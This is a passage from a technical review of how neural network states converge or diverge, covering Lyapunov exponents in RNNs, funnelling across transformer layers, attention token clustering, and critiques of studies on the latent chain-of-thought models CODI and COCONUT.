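Expansion also makes networks hard to train, even for counting. Wiles and Elman's networks lost their solutions as training continued. After three million letters, none was correct beyond n = 11, although adjusting the best one's weights by hand extended it to n = 85. According to Wiles and colleagues, training is unstable because counting far requires one unit to converge slowly and the other to diverge slowly. Both units therefore need eigenvalues near −1, the boundary between converging and diverging oscillation. A small weight update can push a unit across that boundary, turning its attractor into a repeller.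 Training was more stable with a search that kept new weights only if they improved the predictions, and one network trained this way reached n = 49.

Chaotic networks are hard to train because the gradient from a later error passes back through the product of the Jacobians in between, the same product that defines the Lyapunov exponents. With an exponent of 0.69, a small change in the state grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2022) proves that gradients stay bounded if a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, but diverge for almost every run in the basin of a chaotic attractor. The proof also covers LSTMs.

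Forbidding expansion would keep the gradients bounded, but a network without positive Lyapunov exponents can't reproduce data from a chaotic system. Gradient clipping, a common remedy that caps the size of the gradient, performed much worse in one set of experiments than sparse forcing, which replaces the network's state every τ steps with one computed from the recorded data. This replacement cuts the product of Jacobians and returns the network to the recorded trajectory.

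"On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs" recommends resetting a network's state to match the training data every τ = ln 2 ÷ λ steps, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and τ is the time in which a small gap between states doubles. For temperatures from a weather station in Jena, λ was 0.016 per step, which gives τ ≈ 43, and networks trained with intervals near this value reproduced the data best. In an example with the Lorenz system, an LSTM did well with τ = 30 but badly with τ = 5, which was too short for it to learn the slower patterns, and with τ = 200, which let the gradients explode.

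The method depends on records from which one can compute the correct state, and a hidden reasoning step leaves none. Mikhaeil and colleagues add that it is unclear how best to define a Lyapunov spectrum for language.

### Does expansion mean exploring alternatives?

Duraipandian and colleagues call COCONUT expanding, but that label alone is not enough to conclude that a model explores several answers before it picks one. For that, neighbouring states must separate, the separated states must stand for different candidate answers, a single run must pass through several of these candidates, and the model must compare them.

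Even when separation is well established, the separated states may not represent rival answers. In the counting network, the runs for aaa and aaaa separate as the network reads b's because the two strings must be followed by different numbers of b's. Neither run represents alternative answers. In a large model, states may also separate along directions that don't affect the output.

Even if the separated states do stand for different answers, the separation is a fact about two runs, and exploration is a claim about one. All four combinations are possible:

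| Update | Do neighbouring runs separate? | Does one run visit several regions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5z | no | no, it goes to 0 |
| tanh(2z), starting on either side of 0 | yes | no, it goes to one attractor |
| −tanh(2z), starting near 0.96 | no | yes, it alternates between 0.96 and −0.96 |
| doubling on the circle | yes | yes |

A model could therefore list candidates in a fixed order while shrinking every gap between its states. A model that expands those gaps could go straight to one answer, and a small change in its starting state could change which answer it reaches.

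The exploration argument is strongest for bounded chaos, since a typical run of the doubling map eventually comes close to every point on the circle. If candidate answers occupied regions of a chaotic attractor, one long run would visit them. But a run visits a region covering 1% of the circle only about once every 100 steps on average, and a run of six latent thoughts can visit at most six regions. The chaos may also be transient. A search would still need a test for good answers, and some way to stop at them or remember them, because the doubling map leaves every region it enters.

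To find out whether a run visits several candidate answers, we have to decode its state at each step and see whether the decoded answer changes. A trained decoder needs a control, since it might work out the answer itself from information in the state. To test whether the model uses a decoded candidate, we could change that candidate in the state and check whether the final answer changes.

If several copies of a model start from slightly different states and reach different answers, together they cover several alternatives, and a vote or a checker could choose among them. The whole procedure then performs the search, and expansion helps only by making the copies differ. A single state might also hold several candidates in different directions of the same vector, but we can learn little about this from whether neighbouring runs separate.

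### The proposal that useful networks sit near zero

If contraction erases information and expansion amplifies noise, a model may compute best between the two, where its largest Lyapunov exponent is close to zero. Several researchers have reported that this region, called the edge of chaos, is associated with good performance in neural networks. Tomihari and Karakida extend the idea to looped attention. In their model, iterated self-attention, each loop adds the puzzle and the output of an attention layer to the state, then rescales every token's vector.

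One study varied the step size and the size of the weights, and compared each model's accuracy on Sudoku with its largest Lyapunov exponent. Only models that rescaled their vectors reached high accuracy. The exponents of these models clustered around zero, with the successful ones at about +0.1. Symmetric weights make each update lower an energy function, so models with such weights tend to settle. These models had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

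The poor accuracy in this comparison may come from short training. Full training was unstable for the symmetric models and for those without rescaling, so Tomihari and Karakida trained them for one pass through the data, compared with 100 passes for the standard models. All the models also lacked the MLP blocks that a normal transformer has, which further weakens the comparison.

The experiments with training penalties come closer to a causal test. A penalty that pushed the weights towards symmetry made the dynamics more convergent and lowered accuracy. Another penalty pulled the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1 and raised accuracy on puzzles harder than those in training. But each penalty changes more than the exponent. Symmetric weights, for example, also restrict which functions an attention layer can compute.

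Whether an exponent counts as close to zero depends on its product with the length of the run. At an exponent of 0.1, a small gap grows about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training, but it would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ over 500 loops if it never reached a plateau.

An exponent of zero is neither sufficient nor necessary for good computation. The map z → z has an exponent of exactly zero and computes nothing. The tanh network for parity has an exponent of about −1.8 but works on strings of any length, because it needs to store only one bit. The halving and doubling counter has an average exponent of zero over a complete string, but it contracts on every a and expands on every b. Its errors double with each b, which limits the counter, but the average does not show this growth.

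A fairer test of the proposal would be to train all the models to completion, estimate their exponents on many puzzles, and compare tasks that need different amounts of memory. If the best exponent differed between tasks, that would be evidence against zero being optimal for all of them.

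## Convergence and expansion across the layers of a transformer

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a state that layer 8 leaves unchanged will normally change at layer 9. The forward pass also ends after the last layer, whether or not the state has settled. "Attractor" is therefore only an analogy here, but we can test whether two states that differ at one layer are closer together at a later one.

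Lyapunov exponents over layers also have to be finite-time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) computes each one by dividing the logarithm of a singular value of the whole pass's Jacobian by the number of layers. If 32 layers together stretch a difference tenfold, the exponent is 0.07.

We also have to decide whether to measure gaps in absolute terms or relative to the length of the state, because the state gets longer across the layers. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 40-layer Qwen model, the state lengthens by a factor of about 1.32 per layer over the first ten layers and 1.08 per layer after that. The second rate compounds to about eightfold growth by layer 38. A gap that also grows eightfold over those layers has expanded in absolute terms but not relative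 to the state. Relative size probably matters more, because the next layer normalises the state before reading it.

### Moving Llama's state somewhere else

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts tested for attractor-like behaviour by moving the state partway through a forward pass, which they called "teleporting". They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and found the two directions in which its states varied most. Then they gave the model one sentence ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."), replaced the state at a chosen layer with a point from a grid in the plane of those two directions, and let the pass continue.

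States that were moved at layers 7, 15 or 23 tended to return to their usual path. Those moved at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but these results fit the middle ones better. We can learn little from the failure at layer 31, since a state moved at the last layer has almost no time to recover.

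A grid point fixes only two of the state's 4,096 coordinates in the new axes. The other 4,094 took their average values over all the passages and layers, so each replacement state lost most of the information from the prompt. The return to the usual path therefore shows that the middle layers push states towards the region where states at that depth normally lie, but not that they recover the meaning of the sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large changes to the state may not show how a model responds to subtler ones.

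### Expansion in every layer, funnelling over the whole pass

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again using 1,000 passages. They counted a direction as expanding if its eigenvalue was larger than 1 in magnitude, and every layer had some. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, 17 to 30% of directions were expanding, a lower share than in the layers before and after. That roughly fits the teleporting result, although states also recovered at layer 23, which is outside this range.

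About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so the layer rotates the state as well as stretching or shrinking it. This is weak evidence of learned structure, because a random matrix of this size has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which makes nearly 99% of its eigenvalues complex.

To measure the layers' combined effect, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the square of the singular value σᵢ divided by the sum of all the squares. It equals 4,096 if the map stretches all 4,096 directions equally and 1 if it collapses all but one. It was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole pass.

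OLMo's developers published its weights from before training, which gives a baseline. The untrained model's effective rank was about 4,006 for the last layer and 326 for the whole pass, so stacking layers narrows the range of directions even without training. Training lowered the whole-pass figure to about 42. The paper calls this a drop of two orders of magnitude, but its own numbers show a drop by a factor of about eight.

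A transformer can expand some directions in every layer and still funnel its activations into a few directions over the whole pass. Suppose that each layer doubles a random half of the 4,096 coordinates and halves the rest. After 32 layers, a typical coordinate has doubled 16 times and halved 16 times, so it is back at its original size. But a few coordinates will have doubled far more often by chance, and the largest will typically have doubled about 26 times and halved about six times, making it about a million times its original size. The effective rank is about 2,560 after one layer and usually below ten after 32.

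This example doesn't require consecutive layers to stretch the same directions, and in Llama they mostly don't. The overlap between the directions one layer stretches most and those the next layer is most sensitive to was 0.016, the value expected by chance. This fits Farid's results for Pythia.

Effective rank measures how unevenly a map stretches different directions, not how much it shrinks them. A map that stretched one direction a hundredfold and left the other 4,095 alone would have an effective rank of about 20, yet it would shrink no differences. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven input directions "survive" the pass, but their result for Llama means that a few differences become much larger than all the others.

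### Removing non-normality

The random example only stretches and shrinks along fixed axes. Real layers are also non-normal, like the earlier map (x, y) → (0.9x + 10y, 0.9y), in which differences in y feed into x. The matrix of that map has its eigenvalues, both 0.9, on the diagonal and the 10 above it. Any square matrix takes this triangular form in suitable perpendicular axes, if we allow complex numbers. Fernando and Guitchounts put each layer's Jacobian in this form and rescaled only the entries above the diagonal, which left the eigenvalues unchanged. They then recomputed the effective rank for the whole pass, and the baselines from this recomputation differ slightly from those above.

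| Model | Directions | Trained model | Non-normal part removed | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 7.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | 55.5 | 314 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 | 39.3 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. In OLMo this nearly undid the effect of training. In Llama, an effective rank of 45 out of 4,096 is still a strong funnel, so non-normality explains only part of the funneling. The pattern of the learned non-normal part matters as well as its size. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced it with random entries of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo.

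These measurements leave out what attention brings in from earlier words, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each state through a layer as if it were the only token. They also computed the eigenvalues, and made the changes in the table, using a Jacobian averaged over the 1,000 passages, which can behave unlike the Jacobian for any single passage. For example, if a layer multiplies a direction by 2 for one passage and by −2 for another, the average of the two Jacobians maps that direction to zero. Ostrow and colleagues found that in four open models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians.

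For extremely small changes, rounding can matter more than the Jacobian. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes perturbations of 10⁻¹⁰ that grew by very large factors in the later layers, at similar rates in every direction, whereas the Jacobian would predict very different rates depending on direction. Such growth may not affect the answer, since a change of 10⁻¹⁰ that grows a millionfold is still only 0.0001.

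### Does a transformer pass become chaotic?

Li and colleagues argue that the deeper layers of a language model are chaotic, and that its reasoning depends on this. To calculate a layer's "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", they changed one number in the input state of one token, ran the layer, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the change in each output number to the change in the input. Positive values count as divergence. For the sentence "Cats are animals", the Qwen model's shallow layers mostly converged by this measure and its deep layers mostly diverged.

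This measure can't show whether the states themselves separate. The state has 5,120 numbers per token. If each changes by 2% of the nudge, every one counts as converging, yet the total change is about 1.4 times the nudge, since √5,120 × 0.02 ≈ 1.43. Results from a single layer can't show sustained exponential growth either.

Li and colleagues also set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero in every layer, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This fragility is compatible with chaos but doesn't require it. Chaos would mean that a single small change grows by itself, whereas this intervention changes the state again at each layer.

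### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

A more direct way to see how a forward pass changes the difference between two states is to blend them and measure the effect on the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", and recorded the last token's state after the first layer for each. They then reran the first prompt with that state replaced by mixtures of the two, moving from the first prompt's state to the second's in 50 steps, and measured how far the final state shifted.

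For pairs like this one, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the two prompts had nearly the same meaning, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the space of states contains "stable regions" separated by sharp boundaries, and that within each region the output barely depends on the exact state.

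Applying tanh(2z) repeatedly produces the same shape. Five updates take 0.5 to 0.96 and 0.1 to 0.94, but they take −0.1 to −0.94. As the starting value moves from −0.5 to 0.5, the result stays nearly flat, jumps close to 0, and is nearly flat again. More updates make the jump sharper. A stack of different layers could sharpen a boundary in the same way, since the map doesn't have to be the same each time. Consistent with this, in a 28-layer Qwen model the jump was smoother when Janiak and colleagues blended the states after the seventh layer, which leaves fewer layers to sharpen it.

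The boundaries form during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, untrained models responded almost linearly to the blend, and the response curves became steeper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

They also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the unrelated pairs, those with the gentlest curves consistently shared the same last token, while those with the steepest did not. For example, the texts in one pair with a gentle curve ended in "And when the" and "I am in the". After a single layer, the state at the last position probably still reflects mainly which word is there, so many of the boundaries may separate words rather than meanings. The "mist" and "dust" example is evidence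 against this, since its last words differ.

Stable regions can coexist with the expanding directions that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, because a blend follows only one line through the space, while a Jacobian covers every direction at one point. A state may be on a flat stretch of the line towards one prompt and still be sensitive in a few other directions.

### Tokens that move towards each other

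Attention can also bring the tokens of a single sequence closer together, which is different from two runs converging at the same position. Attention gives each token a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on those most similar to it, so similar tokens tend to move toward each other.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, proved that tokens tend to cluster if every layer has the same weights, and that the locations of the clusters depend on the initial tokens. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) describes how, in a simplified model, tokens typically gather quickly into a few clusters, stay there for a very long time and eventually merge into a single cluster.

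A small example shows why the last stage is so slow. Suppose three tokens lie on a circle at 0°, 10° and 90°, and the attention weight between two tokens is proportional to exp(9 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The token at 0° gives only about 1/15,000 of its attention to the token at 90°, so it merges with the token at 10° long before it moves noticeably towards the one at 90°.

In language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) shows that tokens still end in a single cluster, but in a simulation the intermediate clusters hardly moved until at least time 500. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a 32-layer model would end long before the clusters merged. Weights that vary from layer to layer can also keep clusters apart. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a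 token to a ball on a hill whose top shifts back and forth so quickly that the ball never rolls off either side.

Researchers disagree about whether clustering is good for a model. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* treats a single cluster as a loss of expressive power and several long-lived clusters as desirable. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) interprets clusters in the output favourably, as representing a small number of possible outcomes for a missing word.

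*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a LessWrong post, tests the theory on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, a model that reuses one layer's weights at every depth. It measures the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9. That share reached about 0.87 to 0.97 in the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.01 to 0.16 in the two largest. It levelled off at about 0.75 in an untrained copy of GPT-2 Large, and reached 1.0 by about the third layer in an untrained ALBERT, far sooner than in the trained one. Training therefore seems to resist the merging that the architecture produces by default. High cosines can also arise if all the vectors share one large component, so they don't prove that the tokens have become interchangeable.

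Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, argue that convergence hurts performance. They analysed attention without the MLPs or the rescaling between layers. Suppose two one-dimensional tokens have the values 1 and 2. If attention adds the weighted average to each token, both grow, and the larger one grows faster because it gives more weight to itself. If attention subtracts the average, both shrink towards zero. They derived matrix versions of these conditions, then trained full transformers whose attention weights had to satisfy them.

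| Weights constrained towards | WikiText-103, test perplexity (lower is better) | EnWik8, bits per character (lower is better) | ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| convergence | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
| a mixture | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| divergence | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The order is the same on all three tasks, but the differences are small. Forced convergence raised WikiText perplexity by about 2%, and forced divergence lowered it by about 1%. The constraints also limit which functions attention can compute, so the dynamics may not be the cause of these differences. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent the distance between two tokens in attention, made tokens diverge faster than an older method did in the models tested.

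The groups disagree partly because they measure different things. For Pham and colleagues, convergence means that the vectors shrink to zero, and diverging tokens form a few groups, each moving off in one direction. The clustering theory puts all the vectors on a sphere, where only direction counts, so diverging tokens would appear as clusters. A model can't tell tokens apart if their vectors all shrink to zero or merge into one direction, but neither result shows that a few clusters are harmful.

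Selective state space models such as Mamba replace attention with a state that the model updates as it reads the text. *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models* (2024) treats their depth as time t and finds a similar result. In its simplified model, tokens either shrink to zero in proportion to 1/√t or grow without limit. Shrinking may harm performance because every token ends up the same. As with attention, these results describe the limit of infinite depth, and real models stop much earlier.

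### What this allows in a single pass

Stable regions make a model well suited to sorting inputs into categories. Many slightly different states lead to nearly the same output, so the pass can absorb small errors, much as the tanh network for parity removed them after every token. In a multi-step problem, a flat region around each possible intermediate result would stop errors from accumulating between steps. However, Janiak and colleagues measured only the final output, so it is not known whether intermediate results have this protection. The number of layers also limits how many steps one pass can fit and how often it can correct errors.

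The drawback is that a small change near a boundary can switch the output from one category to another. Blended states are artificial, and it is unknown how often ordinary prompts land near a boundary.

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) describe something closer to gradual categorisation in three small models. They gave the models ambiguous words in two contexts, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" for savings. In GPT-2, the distance between the states for the two contexts grew from 0.11 to 0.67, beginning about a fifth of the way through the layers. This is weak evidence, because the plot's caption refers to "mock data". The two contexts are also different inputs, so the growing distance doesn't show that the model would amplify a small error in either state.

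## Latent chain of thought: is CODI convergent and COCONUT expanding?

Each latent thought takes a full pass through the model with the same weights, so a sequence of latent thoughts is closer to a repeated map than the sequence of layers in a single pass is.

### How each model learns to reason in vectors

COCONUT starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training then removes that text in stages. According to *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c thoughts, where c is 2 for GSM8K. Each thought is the last hidden state after the final normalisation layer, and it becomes the next input unchanged. After three stages, a last one drops the remaining text, which leaves six thoughts followed by the answer. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought has to help predict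 that text but doesn't have to match the step it replaces.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both teacher and student, without stages. In every layer, an extra loss pulls the student's hidden vectors towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Without that loss, accuracy on GSM8K falls from 43.7% to 24.5%. CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network and a normalisation before feeding it back into the model.

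CODI and COCONUT differ in both their training objective and the map that turns one thought into the next input, so either could explain any difference in their dynamics.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second decoder to either method during training. The decoder receives one thought at a time and learns to write the text of the matching reasoning step. It is discarded after training. On GPT-2, this raised COCONUT's GSM8K accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8% and CODI's from 42.0% to 42.6%. Wei, Liu and colleagues wanted to fix a problem they call latent instability. When they increased COCONUT's thoughts from four to five, training collapsed, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, and the thoughts became nearly identical to one another. "Instability" here means that training fails, not that neighbouring states move apart.

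### Six states per problem

Duraipandian and colleagues analysed four released models built on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters): CODI and COCONUT, each with and without SIM-CoT. They ran the models on all 8,792 GSM8K problems and recorded the 768-dimensional hidden vector at each of the six latent thoughts. About 85% of the problems come from GSM8K's training split, which the models' training data extends, so the results mostly describe behaviour on familiar problems.

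| Measure | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | COCONUT | COCONUT with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each move between thoughts | roughly constant | falls steadily | drops from the second thought to the third | steady |
| Log ratio of each move's length to the one before | negative throughout | more negative | sharp positive spike at step 3 | flat, no spike |
| Cosine between successive moves | mostly negative | near 0 | negative, near 0 at step 3, negative again | negative throughout |
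| Total path length | longer than COCONUT's | shorter than without SIM-CoT | shorter than CODI's | almost unchanged |
| Two-dimensional plot of fitted linear modes | two tight lobes | tighter lobes | spreads outward like a butterfly | same shape, less spread |

They base their two labels on the plots and on the log ratio, which they treat as a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent. They interpret negative values as the model committing to a single path, and COCONUT's spike as "a genuine exploration phase". They say SIM-CoT tightens both behaviours without changing the underlying dynamics.

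In their methods section, they more cautiously call the signs of the ratio potential signatures of exploring and stabilising, and add that linking them to reasoning would need causal validation. They also note that shrinking moves need not lead to a correct answer, and that they studied mainly one dataset and one small model.

The paper's discussion section states that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models, with and without SIM-CoT.

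### What the ratio of step lengths measures

The five moves between six thoughts have lengths m₁ to m₅. The measure takes four values, ln(m₂/m₁), ln(m₃/m₂), ln(m₄/m₃) and ln(m₅/m₄). Their sum is ln(m₅/m₁) because every other length cancels, so the average over the chain depends only on the lengths of the first and last moves.

For the halving map, this average equals the Lyapunov exponent. In general it doesn't, and it can have the wrong sign. The table gives this average for three maps, with moves on the circle measured along the shorter arc.

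| Update | Average ratio over six states | Long-run average ratio | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5z, from 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| doubling on the circle, from 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + 2ᵗ, from 0 | 0.59 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Starting from 0.3, the doubling map gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Neighbouring states separate, but moves can't exceed 0.5, so they can't keep growing, and for almost every starting point the long-run average of the ratio is 0. In the third row, the state goes through 0, 1, 2.5, 5.25, 10.6 and 21.3. Its moves get longer because the added term grows, yet the distance between two runs with different starting states halves at every step.

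Latent thoughts resemble the third row in that the context grows with each thought, so the map changes from step to step. A longer move may therefore reflect the new context rather than sensitivity to the previous thought.

COCONUT's spike may have a simpler explanation. The value at step 3 compares the move from the third thought to the fourth with the move from the second to the third, which is unusually short in the table of results. A single short move is enough to produce a spike. For example, if the five moves had lengths 10, 5, 10, 10 and 10, the log ratios would be −0.69, 0.69, 0 and 0. Duraipandian and colleagues read the short move as possible premature convergence and the spike that follows as exploration, but the spike may just result from the short move.

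The spike also vanishes under SIM-CoT. If the spike is the sign of expansion, then SIM-CoT changed the dynamics, and the model without the spike is the more accurate one. But the comparison is confounded because the plain and SIM-CoT models came from different groups' releases.

Negative cosines between moves also need a control. If six vectors are drawn independently from one distribution in 768 dimensions, with no dynamics, successive moves will have a cosine of about −0.5, because the vector that ends one move begins the next. The moves will be nearly equal in length, so the log ratio will be about 0. Shuffling the thoughts would show whether their order matters.

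### The noise test and the plots

The only test that compares two runs of the same problem is in the appendix. Duraipandian and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0 to the input embeddings, three times per problem, and measured how far each thought moved relative to its length. COCONUT's thoughts moved proportionally more than CODI's at all three levels. At 0.01 and 0.1, thoughts moved more on problems the model got wrong.

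This fits COCONUT being more sensitive to its input, but the appendix attributes the difference to COCONUT's shorter vectors, which make the same displacement look larger. The curves also cover only the SIM-CoT versions, so they don't test the plain COCONUT that had the spike. The noise is also large compared with the entries of GPT-2 small's token embeddings, which are typically about 0.14. Noise of 0.1 is nearly as big as those entries, and noise of 1.0 is much bigger.

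The noise also goes into the question, which feeds into every later thought. If two runs of the halving map with a constant input, z → 0.5z + u, start from the same state but their inputs differ by 0.01, the gap between them grows from 0.01 to 0.015, 0.0175 and 0.01875, toward a limit of 0.02. This happens even though the map halves any gap between states when the inputs are equal. So even a gap that widened from thought to thought wouldn't show expansion. Testing for expansion requires perturbing a thought while keeping the question fixed.

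The plots pool thousands of problems, so a widening cloud shows how the states depend on the question, not whether neighbouring states separate. The plots are also inconsistent. In the three-dimensional plot of linear modes, CODI with SIM-CoT spreads outward as COCONUT does, although CODI with SIM-CoT has the most negative step ratios of the four models. In the t-SNE plot, COCONUT's last thoughts gather in one small region, which the appendix describes as an attractor.

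Dynamic mode decomposition, the method behind the lobes and the butterfly, fits a linear map to a sequence of states. Six states in 768 dimensions give five transitions, and if the first five states are linearly independent, some linear map reproduces all five transitions exactly. A good fit to one problem's thoughts is therefore guaranteed, and the map's eigenvalues are not evidence of what a seventh thought would do.

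### Do the thoughts carry the reasoning?

Whether the thoughts converge matters less if the model can answer without them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small versions of CODI and COCONUT, then skipped the thoughts at test time. They also trained a control that keeps COCONUT's staged training but replaces the thoughts with learned filler tokens, so no thought is fed back into the model.

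| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Arithmetic, thoughts removed | Graph puzzles (ProsQA) | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Filler tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

ProsQA asks the model to find a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" that links two concepts. Both models do as well on it without their latent thoughts, but much worse on arithmetic. COCONUT's drop on arithmetic probably overstates how much it relies on those thoughts. Without them it scores 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* reports for GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so some of the loss probably comes from an input format that was absent from its training.

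A more direct test by Aswal and colleagues supports this. They ran the models on one question while restoring the thoughts from another. On arithmetic, restoring all six thoughts brought back more of the original output than restoring the question did, in both COCONUT and CODI. On the graph puzzles, restoring the thoughts had no effect. The stability labels come from arithmetic, so they at least describe vectors that the models use.

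Other experiments found that models made little use of the latent thoughts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions in COCONUT versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, this barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (60.9% to 61.0%), while swapping written reasoning cut it from 62.8% to 43.4%. But these models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles and may not have needed it to answer exam questions.

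In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), Kshirsagar trained a COCONUT-style version of Qwen3-14B to play chess and measured how often its moves were legal. Replacing its thoughts with noise or with one fixed vector made no difference, and removing them had little effect. Replacing them with exact zeros cut legal moves from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning, and from 61% to 9% after it. Since the content of the thoughts doesn't matter, zeros presumably do damage because the model has never received such an input.

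*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that zeroing a single thought changes the answer more often in COCONUT than in CODI when both use the same base model, especially on GSM8K. We'd expect this if COCONUT were expanding and CODI convergent. But we'd also see it if COCONUT relied more on its thoughts, or handled the unusual input that zeroing creates less well, even if every small difference between its states shrank.

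Short moves may be a sign of idle thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found that thoughts with little influence on the output often hardly change from step to step. If a model finishes its calculation after three thoughts and holds the result for three more, its moves will shrink whether a nudge would fade or grow.

Something like this happens in a small CODI model that Liang and Pan (2026) trained for *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* on a task with known intermediate values. The model reads numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, …, starts from s₁ = x₁, and repeatedly computes s ← s·x + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50. With three numbers, the one intermediate value was readable at all six thoughts. But when Liang and Pan corrupted x₂ and restored the original hidden states one position at a time, accuracy recovered only when they restored the marker that opens the latent phase or one of the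 first two thoughts. Restoring later thoughts had no effect. Information about the last number went directly to the token before the answer.

With five or more numbers, the model no longer held a full chain of intermediates, and only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan trace this to the arithmetic. Multiplying any multiple of 5 by 10 gives remainder 0 modulo 50, so that step merges ten possible intermediate values into one. About 59% of the possible multipliers merge some values, and on average fewer than one number follows the last such merge. The model can therefore do fairly well by tracking only the end of the calculation. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step merges values, and both the accuracy and the readability of the intermediates collapsed.

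This convergence is useful, like the merging of states in the parity network, but it comes from the task. None of these experiments shows whether CODI's own update shrinks small errors in an intermediate value.

### Exploring versus committing

The claim that COCONUT explores several paths at once comes from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which compares the model's thoughts to a breadth-first search. To test this on ProsQA, the researchers made the model continue in words after a given number of thoughts and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one example, the leading candidate had a probability of 0.33 after one thought, and a different branch led with 0.87 after two. Across the test set, probability was also more concentrated after the second thought than after the first.

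So the candidates narrow as the chain goes on. If this is exploration, it is the opposite of the outward spread that Duraipandian and colleagues treat as a sign of exploration.

The pattern also doesn't depend on feeding thoughts back. Aswal and colleagues found that the probability of the correct branch rose in the same way in the filler-token control. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The staged training seems to produce the pattern, and the model doesn't need its thoughts on these puzzles.

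A direct comparison of the two models goes against describing CODI as convergent and COCONUT as expanding. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sampled repeated runs on yes-or-no questions, kept the questions that drew both answers, and measured how much probability the less likely answer retained at each thought. When a probe read the thoughts, CODI kept more probability on the less likely answer than COCONUT did. When the paper scored the answers through the model's normal output, one answer dominated from early on in both models. The result depends on the readout and comes from questions about general knowledge, not arithmetic, but neither readout showed COCONUT keeping both answers open while CODI settled on one.

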